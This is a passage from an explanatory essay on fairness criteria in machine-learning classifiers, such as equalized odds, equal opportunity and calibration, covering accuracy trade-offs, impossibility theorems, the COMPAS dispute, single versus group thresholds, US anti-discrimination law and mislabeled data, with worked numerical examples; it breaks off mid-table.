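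A classifier that predicts X instead has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It makes 200 mistakes, an error rate of 20%. No other classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a lower error rate, because the two groups have the same ROC curve, and its corner at (0.2, 0.8) gives the fewest mistakes when both groups must share a point. Dropping the condition on false positive rates doesn't reduce the error, so equal opportunity also raises the error rate by 10 percentage points here.

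Suppose a developer trains the unconstrained classifier and post-processes its yes-or-no predictions. The classifier gives everyone in a group the same prediction, so post-processing can only accept each member of that group with the same probability. That probability is both the group's true positive rate and its false positive rate, and equalized odds requires it to be the same for both groups. The corrected classifier therefore either predicts at random or gives everyone the same prediction, and its error rate is 50%.

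### The price of the criterion and the price of the method

Equalized odds accounts for only 10 of the 40 points between 10% and 50%. The other 30 come from discarding X before making the correction. If the developer had kept the probabilities in the last column, post-processing could have accepted only the people at 97% in one group and those at 31% or above in the other, which is the same as predicting X.

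Post-processing can lose accuracy even when it starts from a score. Woodworth and colleagues also consider linear models that may use only one feature. The best such model by squared error is 0.8A + 0.1. Its score again has one value per group, so post-processing can only produce a constant, with a squared error of 0.25. The fair one-feature model 0.6X + 0.2 has a squared error of 0.16. They conclude that a developer generally has to include the fairness condition in training.

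As prediction improves, the accuracy lost to equalized odds shrinks, but the accuracy lost to post-processing does not. With ε = 0.01, the unconstrained classifier errs 1% of the time, the fair one 2%, and the post-processed one still 50%. The loss from equalized odds has shrunk to one percentage point, as its defenders would expect, but only because X has improved along with A. If A were the only feature, every fair classifier would be a constant, and equalized odds would raise the error rate by 49 percentage points.

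*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) attributes the loss to data that separate the two labels less well in one group than in the other. It measures separation by Chernoff information, which determines how quickly the error rate can fall as evidence accumulates, and gives a criterion for when extra features would ease the trade-off. Different base rates can also cause a loss. In the example, X separates the labels equally well in both groups, but the base rates are 90% and 10%, so it is most accurate to accept everyone in one group and no one in the other.

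### When a fair classifier exists

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, asked when a useful classifier can satisfy equalized odds, even with unlimited data. The answer depends on whether the classifier may randomise. A deterministic classifier always gives the same prediction to people with the same features and group. Unless it is constant, it satisfies equalized odds only if, for each label, the feature values that lead to acceptance cover the same share of people with that label in every group.

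That condition nearly restates the definition, but it can be very hard to meet when the features have only a few values. In the earlier example with 2,000 people and three score levels, 60% of group A's positives had high scores, 30% had medium scores and 10% had low scores. In group B the shares were 55%, 25% and 20%. A deterministic rule based on score and group has to make the same decision for everyone in a group who has the same score. Group A's true positive rate can then be 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 or 1, and group B's can be 0, 0.2, 0.25, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, 0.8 or 1. Only 0 and 1 are possible for both groups, so the only deterministic rules that satisfy even equal opportunity are to accept everyone or to reject everyone.

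If the features are independent of the group given the label, as X is in the example of Woodworth and colleagues, any classifier that uses only those features satisfies equalized odds. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, assume this kind of independence when they calculate how much information a compressed version of the data can contain about the task. The limit they find therefore comes from their separate caps on compression and on correlation with the group, not from equalized odds.

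Tang and Zhang show that, under mild assumptions, a randomised classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still depend on the features. For each group, the false and true positive rates that post-processing can achieve form a quadrilateral. The groups' quadrilaterals always overlap away from the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, if the original predictions are informative within both groups. The classifier that predicts A doesn't meet this condition because its predictions are constant within each group, which shrinks each quadrilateral to the diagonal.

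They also prove that training with all the features and a fairness constraint can do no worse than training without the constraint and post-processing the result. Post-processing must treat people alike if they have the same group and the same original prediction, which adds what they call "pseudo" constraints. In the example with X and A, it can't separate the 370 people in the top row from the 130 in the row below. The proof compares the best possible results of each approach, and a real training algorithm may not find the best one.

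Randomisation also has a drawback, since two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions. Tang and Zhang warn of harmful social effects, but Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that chance is sometimes the only fair way to distribute something indivisible.

### When nothing beats a constant classifier

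Pinzón and colleagues call a classifier trivially accurate if it is no more accurate than the better of two constant rules, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. They prove that, for some data distributions, every classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is trivially accurate, even if it uses the features. Earlier results of this kind had also required the learning algorithm to protect privacy. Since equalized odds implies equal opportunity, every classifier that satisfies equalized odds is also trivially accurate for these distributions.

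One of their examples, restated for 800 loan applicants, has these numbers:

| | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Expected repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, X = 0 | 200 | 75% | 150 |
| Group A, X = 1 | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Group B, X = 0 | 300 | 45% | 135 |
| Group B, X = 1 | 100 | 75% | 75 |

Accepting everyone makes 280 mistakes, for an accuracy of 65%. The most accurate classifier rejects the 300 people with a 45% chance and makes 250 mistakes, for an accuracy of 68.75%. But its true positive rate is 1 in group A and only 75/210, or 0.36, in group B.

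Suppose the lender tries to keep part of this gain while satisfying equal opportunity. Rejecting 100 of the 300 people prevents 55 defaults and turns away 45 repayers, which saves 10 mistakes. It also lowers group B's true positive rate by 45/210, or 0.21. To lower group A's rate by the same amount with the fewest added mistakes, the lender must reject about 89 of the people with a 75% chance, which adds about 44 mistakes. Every such trade adds more mistakes than it saves, so the lender makes the fewest mistakes by accepting everyone.

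The general theorem uses a similar construction and works for any feature space with at least two values. Group B has two parts, which make up shares s₁ and s₂ of the population and have chances q₁ and q₂ of Y = 1. Group A makes up a share s₃ and has a chance q₃. All six numbers are strictly between 0 and 1. No fair classifier beats accepting everyone if:

- accepting everyone is more accurate than rejecting everyone;
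- q₁ < 1/2, while q₂ and q₃ are above 1/2;
- q₁ + q₃ ≥ 1;
- s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ < s₃q₁.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The 800 applicants violate the last one because group B's repayers make up 0.2625 of the population and s₃q₁ is only 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity*, went on to characterise when equal opportunity and better-than-constant accuracy are compatible. The exact condition also follows from the trade in the example. Rejecting people with a chance q of Y = 1 adds (2q − 1)/q = 2 − 1/q mistakes for every true positive lost, so the cheapest people to reject are those with the lowest q. Let m_a be the lowest chance found in group a, and let P_a be the share of the whole population made up of that group's positives. No fair classifier beats accepting everyone if and only if

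P_A(2 − 1/m_A) + P_B(2 − 1/m_B) ≥ 0

For the 800 applicants, the two terms are 0.258 and −0.058, so the condition holds. If M_a is the highest chance in group a, then no fair classifier beats rejecting everyone if and only if

P_A(1/M_A − 2) + P_B(1/M_B − 2) ≥ 0

Equal opportunity leaves nothing better than a constant exactly when at least one of these inequalities holds.

### How common such distributions are

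Pinzón and colleagues prove that a fair classifier can be more accurate than both constant classifiers whenever each group has some people with a chance above 1/2 and some with a chance below it. Both inequalities then fail because all their terms are negative. The bad cases can therefore occur only if at least one group has no one above 1/2 or no one below it, as in the example, where everyone in group A has at least a 75% chance of repaying.

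A fair classifier can be more accurate than a constant one even in cases that fail this test. In the example with X and A, everyone in one group is above 1/2 and everyone in the other is below it, yet the fair classifier errs 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant classifier.

Pinzón and colleagues suggest using the test on particular data sets, but they do not measure how often real data fail it. The bad distributions do not depend on exact coincidences, because if one of the inequalities holds strictly, it still holds after small changes to the data. These distributions seem most likely where the features are weak or the outcome is rare. A model with many informative features will usually place people on both sides of 1/2 in every group, as the three-level score did. The fair rule based on that score made 483 mistakes, compared with 900 for the best constant rule.

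If the outcome is so rare that no one's chance exceeds 50%, rejecting everyone is the most accurate rule even without a fairness constraint. Accuracy is then a poor measure of success, since it counts both kinds of mistake equally. A lender who breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment should check whether there are applicants on both sides of 82%, rather than 50%.

### Whether a small tolerance helps

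One reply to these results is that no one needs exact equality. The two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues relies on a relevant lemma, which is that removing a gap of α adds at most α to the error rate.

Suppose a classifier has true positive rates of 0.80 in group A and 0.76 in group B, and false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.13. The developer can satisfy equalized odds by moving group A to group B's rates, which are both worse. This raises the error rate by 0.04 among group A's positives and by 0.03 among its negatives, and leaves group B unchanged. The overall error rate therefore rises by at most 0.04, the larger of the two gaps. If the four combinations of group and true label are equally common, it rises by only 0.0175, and a better correction may exist.

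The lemma implies that a developer who has already reached a small gap loses little accuracy by closing it. But an unconstrained classifier may start with a much larger gap. In the example with X and A, the gap is 1, so the lemma gives no useful limit on the loss.

The lemma also weakens the reply. If removing a gap of 0.05 raises the error rate by at most five percentage points, then permitting that gap lowers it by at most five points, and the actual reduction can be much smaller. In the example with X and A, the lowest error rate for a permitted gap of α is 0.20 − 0.10α, so a tolerance of 0.05 reduces it from 20% to 19.5%. For a developer who post-processes the predictions from A alone, the same tolerance reduces the error rate from 50% to 48%. Among the 800 loan applicants, it lets the lender do better than a constant prediction, but raises accuracy only from 65% to 65.3%.

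Straight lines like these are typical. Pinzón and colleagues prove that if the features have finitely many values, the achievable pairs of error rate and gap in true positive rates form a convex polygon. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper limit on any classifier's accuracy for each permitted level of violation of equalized odds. The limit depends on the joint statistics of the features, labels and groups, and they conclude that large statistical differences between groups can make it impossible to have both high accuracy and little bias.

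### Two theorems from 2026

Some newer theorems about unavoidable reductions in accuracy cover less of equalized odds than they first appear to. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) compares groups by the ratio of their average losses. If one group's lowest possible average loss is above zero, requiring equal losses across groups makes the overall loss at least that high. For example, suppose two groups of the same size have lowest possible error rates of 5% and 20%. The best overall error rate is 12.5%, but it rises to at least 20% if both groups must have the same error rate.

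This limit applies to equal overall error rates, which equalized odds does not require. Than extends the framework to equalized odds by counting only false negatives, or only false positives, as the cost. But the theorem assumes that the lowest possible cost is positive, and here it is zero, because accepting everyone produces no false negatives and rejecting everyone produces no false positives.

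Than also proves that, with finite data, no learning algorithm can keep the expected cost ratio below 1/4 for every distribution, even among distributions that a classifier could predict perfectly. A ratio of 1 means equal costs, so this bound alone does not show that the groups must have different costs.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when fairness is approximate and base rates differ, features can keep predictive signal only in proportion to the unfairness they permit. For a yes-or-no classifier, the signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, the signal times their difference, 0.3, can be no larger than the sum of the violations of demographic parity and equalized odds. If that sum is limited to 0.05, the signal is at most 0.17, compared with 0.7 for the classifier in the first example with 200 people.

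The limit applies to the two criteria jointly, so the theorem strengthens the case against combining them but does not quantify how much equalized odds alone reduces accuracy.

### Why fair training can be hard to compute

Even if an accurate fair classifier exists, finding it may take too long. The first step of Woodworth and colleagues' procedure requires minimising the number of training mistakes, which is too slow for most interesting families of classifiers. Without a fairness constraint, developers usually avoid this problem by minimising a convex substitute such as the hinge loss, which penalises each score that is on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. A computer can minimise the hinge loss efficiently for linear models.

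Woodworth and colleagues prove that using hinge loss does not make learning tractable when predictions must satisfy equalized odds. Let L* be the lowest hinge loss of any linear model whose yes-or-no predictions satisfy the criterion exactly. In the worst case, an algorithm needs exponential time to guarantee a predictor whose hinge loss is within a given margin of L* and whose equalized-odds gaps are below a given tolerance, if the margin and tolerance are both below 1/8. This holds even if the algorithm may return a nonlinear or randomised predictor. The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas, a standard problem about random parity equations, is computationally hard.

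The proof puts a hard prediction problem in one group. The other group has only two possible feature values, with probabilities chosen so that a fair predictor with a low loss must also be accurate in the first group. A fast algorithm for fair learning would then predict the hard labels with an error rate of at most about 46%, which is enough of an improvement on guessing to contradict the assumption.

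If its assumption holds, this worst-case result about artificial data rules out any efficient method that is guaranteed to work on all data. It doesn't mean that every fair training run will be slow. It also doesn't contradict the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, which assumes a learner that can solve each weighted training problem.

### Equalized correlations

To make training tractable, Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker criterion called equalized correlations. For a score R, it requires

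σ_RA σ_Y² = σ_RY σ_YA

where σ with two letters is a covariance and σ_Y² is the variance of Y. The score may be correlated with the group, but only as much as their separate correlations with the label would produce. For a linear score this is one linear equation in the weights, so a computer can minimise any convex loss under it efficiently.

In the example with X and A, code each variable as −1 or 1. The covariance is 0.8 between A and Y, 0.6 between X and Y, and 0.48 between X and A. For a score w_X X + w_A A, the criterion becomes

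0.48w_X + w_A = 0.8(0.6w_X + 0.8w_A)

which simplifies to w_A = 0. The constraint removes the protected attribute and leaves X, the best fair predictor under equalized odds as well.

For squared error, the developer can reach the same answer by correcting an ordinary linear score. Least squares gives 0.28X + 0.67A. Multiplying this by 2.14 and subtracting 1.42A leaves 0.6X. Woodworth and colleagues prove that such a correction always gives the best linear score under equalized correlations, and that it needs only the original score, the group and a few covariances. The correction works here because the score still contains X, unlike the yes-or-no prediction.

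This criterion is convenient but gives a weaker guarantee. With two groups and two labels, it requires a weighted sum of two gaps in average scores, one among positives and one among negatives, to be zero. The gaps can therefore cancel if one group receives higher scores than the other among positives and lower scores among negatives. Even if both gaps were zero, the error rates could still differ, as they can under the constraint of Donini and colleagues.

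Equalized correlations and equalized odds are equivalent for linear scores if the features, group and outcome are jointly Gaussian. Yes-or-no labels never meet this condition. Tang and Zhang show that the assumption also matters for continuous outcomes. In their linear model, two independent noise terms affect the feature and the outcome. If at most one of them is Gaussian, then under mild conditions no linear prediction that uses the feature satisfies equalized odds.

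### Accuracy and total unfairness

The weighted sum of gaps in equalized correlations is also one side of a trade-off that Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe. Their identity applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. It states that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(group 1 | Y = 1) − P(group 1 | Y = 0)]

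Imbalance is the weighted sum of two gaps between groups, one in the average score among positives and the other in the average score among negatives. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between groups in the share of people with Y = 1 at each score. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. Greater accuracy shrinks this budget, so they regard accuracy and fairness as complements in binary prediction, though they accept that accuracy can still conflict with a particular criterion.

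The example with X and A shows both effects. Elzayn and Goldin apply the identity to a classifier by giving each accepted person a score equal to the share of accepted people with Y = 1, and each rejected person the corresponding share among rejected people. The term in brackets is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The classifier that predicts A has a mean squared error of 0.09 and a budget of 0.072, all of it imbalance. The classifier that predicts X has a mean squared error of 0.16 and a budget of 0.128, all of it miscalibration.

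Equalized odds has thus removed one kind of unfairness and created a larger amount of another, at least by this measure. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the measure, and Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that the two kinds of unfairness matter equally. But the miscalibration in the example is large. Among the people the fair classifier accepts, 97% of those with A = 1 have Y = 1, compared with 31% of those with A = 0.

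## The objection from calibrated scores and a single threshold

Equalized odds compares people who share an outcome, but a lender or judge has to decide before knowing the outcome, with only an estimate of risk. Critics argue that fairness should therefore depend on risk, so a score should mean the same thing in every group and people with the same risk should receive the same decision. Both requirements usually conflict with equal error rates.

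### An identity that links the error rates

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people predicted positive who have Y = 1. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how it depends on the error rates and the base rate p. Among n people, a classifier has TPR × p × n true positives, and for each of these it has (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)n people with Y = 0 gives

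FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Predictive parity is therefore incompatible with equalized odds when base rates differ, except in extreme cases such as a classifier with no false positives.

The classifier in the first example with 200 people satisfies equalized odds, so its PPV differs between the groups. It is 48/52 = 92% in group A, where the base rate is 0.6, and 24/31 = 77% in group B, where the base rate is 0.3. To reach 92% in group B with the same true positive rate, the classifier would have to accept two of that group's defaulters instead of seven. Group B's false positive rate would then be 0.03, compared with 0.10 in group A. Equal opportunity would still hold, so the identity does not rule out satisfying both it and predictive parity.

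### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. A positive prediction here means high risk. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

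Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Other researchers defended it, arguing that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

The two sides were describing the same data. Chouldechova reports reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, if PPVs and true positive rates were equal across the groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. Putting ProPublica's error rates into the identity gives PPVs of about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

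Unequal error rates have consequences even when they are mathematically unavoidable. If a high-risk rating added 10 months to a sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend, because their false positive rate is 22 percentage points higher.

ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the error had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates is an average over people with the same label.

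### Why calibrated scores have unequal averages

A similar conflict affects scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People with Y = 1 have the same average score in every group.
- People with Y = 0 have the same average score in every group.

A score that satisfies equalized odds meets the last two conditions. By the theorem, a score can meet all three only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

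A short proof starts from the fact that a calibrated score's average in each group equals the base rate p. Let m₁ be the group's average score among people with Y = 1, and m₀ its average among people with Y = 0. Then pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀ = p, which rearranges to

m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁)

If two groups have different base rates but the same m₁ and m₀, this equation holds for both only if m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1. Everyone with Y = 1 then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

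Equal base rates make the conditions compatible but do not guarantee a useful score. In the theorem's proof for that case, everyone's score is the base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Suppose the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, the score is exactly calibrated, and the average score for each true label may differ between the groups by up to 0.05. By the equation above, people with Y = 1 must have an average score of at least 0.93 in group A and 0.88 in group B, which few real scores achieve.

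### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, studied how much of equalized odds is achievable if the score must stay calibrated. They found that a developer can equalize the average error of one kind across groups, or one weighted sum of the two kinds, but not two of these measures at once unless prediction is perfect.

Their method makes the score less informative for the better-predicted group. Suppose the base rates are again 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and repayers' scores average 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B. The lender picks half of group A at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of 0.6. Repayers now average 0.7 in both groups, and the scores are still calibrated. But the average for defaulters rises from 0.30 to 0.45 in group A and stays at 0.13 in group B, so the gap among defaulters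 nearly doubles.

If group B's repayers had an average score below 0.6, replacing every score in group A would still not close the gap. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this problem with COMPAS. Matching the false positive rate of black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than a constant. They also prove that, if the developer cannot improve the original scores, no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors than replacing scores in this way. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates instead of keeping a weakened form of both.

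That choice is not always necessary for yes-or-no decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a classifier can come from applying a cutoff t to some calibrated score if and only if, in every group, at least a share t of the people it accepts have Y = 1 and more than a share 1 − t of the people it rejects have Y = 0.

The classifier in the example with 200 people meets these conditions for any cutoff above 0.25 and up to 0.77. In group A, a calibrated score could be 0.92 for the people the classifier accepts and 0.25 for those it rejects. In group B, the corresponding scores could be 0.77 and 0.09. A single threshold of 0.5 would then satisfy equalized odds.

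But no cutoff works in Woodworth and colleagues' example with X and A, where the fair classifier accepts people with a 31% chance of Y = 1 in one group and rejects people with a 69% chance in the other. Even where a suitable calibrated score exists, it may leave out information that the lender has, and the case for a single threshold concerns the best available estimates of risk.

### One threshold for everyone

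Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) make that argument about pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Let r be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant gains r − c on average. The court therefore does best by detaining everyone whose risk r is above c and releasing everyone else, regardless of group.

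They also prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates usually needs a different threshold for each group. People whose risk falls between the two thresholds then receive different decisions because of their group. The same happens under equal opportunity. In the earlier example with three score levels, the thresholds were 0.69 for group A and 0.32 for group B, so an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying could get a loan only in group B.

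Unequal error rates can arise from a single threshold even when base rates are equal and the lender knows everyone's exact chance of repaying. In this example, each group has 100 people and the lender accepts anyone with a chance above 50%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 people with an 80% chance | 50 people with a 60% chance |
| Rejected | 50 people with a 20% chance | 50 people with a 40% chance |
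| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 80% | 60% |

The error rates differ because they depend on everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it. Economists call this infra-marginality, and it affects predictive values too. An auditor who saw repayment rates of 80% and 60% might suspect that the lender had a lower standard for group B, even though the standard was the same. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that such comparisons can mislead. The argument also weakens Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, which relied on predictive parity.

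Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risks of defendants in Broward County from their records and set a single threshold that detained 30% of them. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, this rule detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. When they equalized these rates while detaining the same number of people, 14% of the detainees were people the single threshold would have released, and estimated violent crime by released defendants rose by 7%.

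Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that using a different threshold for each group can harm both groups. If the right threshold for Broward County is a 25% risk, the best way to equalize false positive rates is to use 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper assigns the 17% threshold to black defendants, but this must be a slip, since closing the gap requires detaining fewer black defendants and more white ones. With the thresholds swapped, the court detains white defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, whom it should release, and releases black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%, whom it should detain. Those releases harm black residents if the defendants' victims mostly live in the same community. In a later paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that formal fairness criteria typically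 lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal at stake.

The argument assumes that a given mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this may be false. Detention might do more damage in some communities than in others, and different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Either could justify different thresholds for different groups, but there is no reason to expect the right thresholds to equalize error rates.

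A single threshold also requires accurate risk estimates, which may have to take the protected attribute into account. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Applying the same cutoff to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for men and women.

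Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute Hardt and colleagues' claim that equal error rates encourage developers to collect better data for the group with more errors. One measure of predictive power is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. In their model of violent reoffending, the AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate for black defendants did not come from poorer information. They could close the gap by discarding information about black defendants until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. But this experiment equalized only false positive rates, while equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates.

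### How a calibrated score can hide discrimination

A score can be calibrated without using the available information about every group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious court official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to score black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but scores every white defendant at 20%. These scores are calibrated, yet with a threshold of 30% for everyone, the court detains the black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants.

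Equalized odds would detect this. Suppose there are 100 black defendants, of whom 50 have a 10% risk, 25 a 20% risk and 25 a 40% risk. The court detains the 25 with a 40% risk, of whom 10 would reoffend and 15 would not. The true positive rate for black defendants is 10/20 = 0.5 and the false positive rate is 15/80 = 0.19, while both rates are zero for white defendants.

A bank could do something similar by scoring applicants only on their neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain areas. It can also happen by accident if a developer leaves out features that matter for one group.

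Supporters of a single threshold would respond by checking whether the score uses all the relevant information. That is a better test when an auditor can see the features. But an outside auditor often has only scores, outcomes and group membership, and so cannot tell whether a gap in error rates comes from missing information or from a real difference in how risk is distributed.

### Two scenarios with the same data

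Hardt and colleagues give a more general version of this problem, using two lending scenarios that produce the same joint distribution of outcomes, groups and scores, although different scores seem fair in each. The outcome Y and the group A are each coded as −1 or 1. Half of the people have A = 1, and the chance of repaying is 88% if A = 1 and 12% if A = −1.

In the first scenario, the lender sees a measure of financial activity, X₂, that equals Y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Given Y, X₂ is independent of the group, so using it as the score satisfies equalized odds. The most accurate score is X₂ + A, which looks like profiling because it gives people a bonus or a penalty for their group.

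In the second scenario, the lender sees income, X₃, which is related to the group and determines the chance of repaying. Two people with the same income have the same chance, whatever their group. The most accurate score is X₃, but it violates equalized odds. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X₃ − A, which gives people with the same income different scores depending on their group.

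Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a most accurate score of 0.5. In both scenarios, each has a 73% chance of repaying. Equalized odds would give the applicant with A = 1 a score of −0.5 and the other a score of 1.5. In the first scenario, these scores equal the applicants' actual levels of financial activity, which differ in a way the most accurate score does not reflect. In the second, the applicants have the same income, and equalized odds creates the difference in their scores.

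Any test that uses only Y, A and the score must give the same result in both scenarios. Seeing the features would not distinguish between them either, because both scenarios could produce the same data on all the features, with X₃ equal to X₂ + A. Telling the scenarios apart requires knowing what the features mean and how they affect repayment. This limits the case for a single threshold as much as the case for equalized odds, because the most accurate score is equally well calibrated in both scenarios.

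### When small differences are acceptable

The impossibility results are less restrictive if a user can tolerate small differences between groups. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.4 and the true positive rate is 0.6 in both groups. If the PPVs are 75% and 70%, the identity gives false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.17. The PPVs and error rates then differ between the groups by at most five percentage points, even though the classifier is far from perfect.

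Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how often this is possible. They derived a formula for the case in which false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy may each differ by up to γ. If the base rates differ by Δ, and Δ is at least 2γ, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates in one group that can meet these limits is

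4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

For γ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives 56%. It counts every combination equally, including those that no classifier could achieve with the available features and those that are worse than guessing.

There is no such formula for PPV, so they used a computer search. With a tolerance of five points, they found many possible combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when the difference was 20. They found more combinations when base rates were close to 50% and when the PPV was high.

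They then tested 32 combinations of prediction task and protected attribute from five real data sets. For each, they looked for a set of people to select such that the false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs were all nearly equal across groups. They found such a set in 29 of the 32 cases. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. In a task about travel times in New York, the base rates of racial groups differed by 21 points, but a solution existed for any selection of between 5% and 55% of the people.

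These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that a model could find them. The search used the true labels to choose people, which no lender or court can do. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate problem. Their result also doesn't answer the argument for a single threshold, because a selection with nearly equal error rates may still exclude people with better chances than some of those selected.

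### Group thresholds and US law

In the United States, explicit group thresholds are often illegal. The rule is clearest in hiring, where Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on these and other grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction, with an exception for some special-purpose credit programmes.

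A court or other public body that set thresholds by race would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored way of pursuing it. The Supreme Court applied this standard in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

In-training constraints partly avoid the problem. The methods of Zafar and colleagues and of Agarwal and colleagues need the protected attribute during training but not for predictions, so two people with the same features face the same rule whatever their group. The statistical objections still apply. When Pleiss and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS data with Zafar and colleagues' constraints, the models lost calibration, just as post-processed ones did. The fair classifier in the example with X and A also does not use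 the group, but it rejects some people with better chances than those it accepts. The two statutes contain no wording on model training, so their text alone does not settle whether an employer or lender may use the protected attribute at that stage.

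## When the recorded labels are biased or missing

Both constraints use averages of the classifier's predictions over examples with the same group and recorded label, so a mislabeled example is counted in the wrong average. How much this distorts a constraint depends on which labels are wrong and on whether the errors are related to the classifier's predictions.

### Positives recorded as negatives

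Suppose group B has 100 people who would repay a loan and 100 who would default. A classifier accepts 80 of the repayers and 10 of the defaulters, so its true positive rate is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.1. Now suppose the lender's records wrongly show half of the repayers, chosen at random, as defaulters.

On average, the classifier accepts 40 of the 50 people still recorded as repayers, so the measured true positive rate is still 0.8. But the 150 recorded defaulters now include 50 repayers, and the classifier accepts 40 of them along with 10 actual defaulters. The measured false positive rate is therefore (10 + 40)/150, or about 0.33.

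Suppose group A is the same size as group B and has the same true rates, but its recorded labels are correct. The classifier then satisfies both criteria on the true labels. On the recorded labels, it still satisfies equal opportunity, but the groups' false positive rates differ by 0.23. If a developer post-processes the predictions to satisfy equalized odds on these records with the fewest recorded mistakes, group B's predictions stay the same and group A's false positive rate rises to 0.33. The lender then accepts about 23 more defaulters from group A, even though the groups' false positive rates were already equal on the true labels.

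### Other labelling errors

Equal opportunity survives in this example because the recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones. Other errors can break it:

| Labelling error in group B | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 50 random positives recorded as negative | 0.80 | 0.33 |
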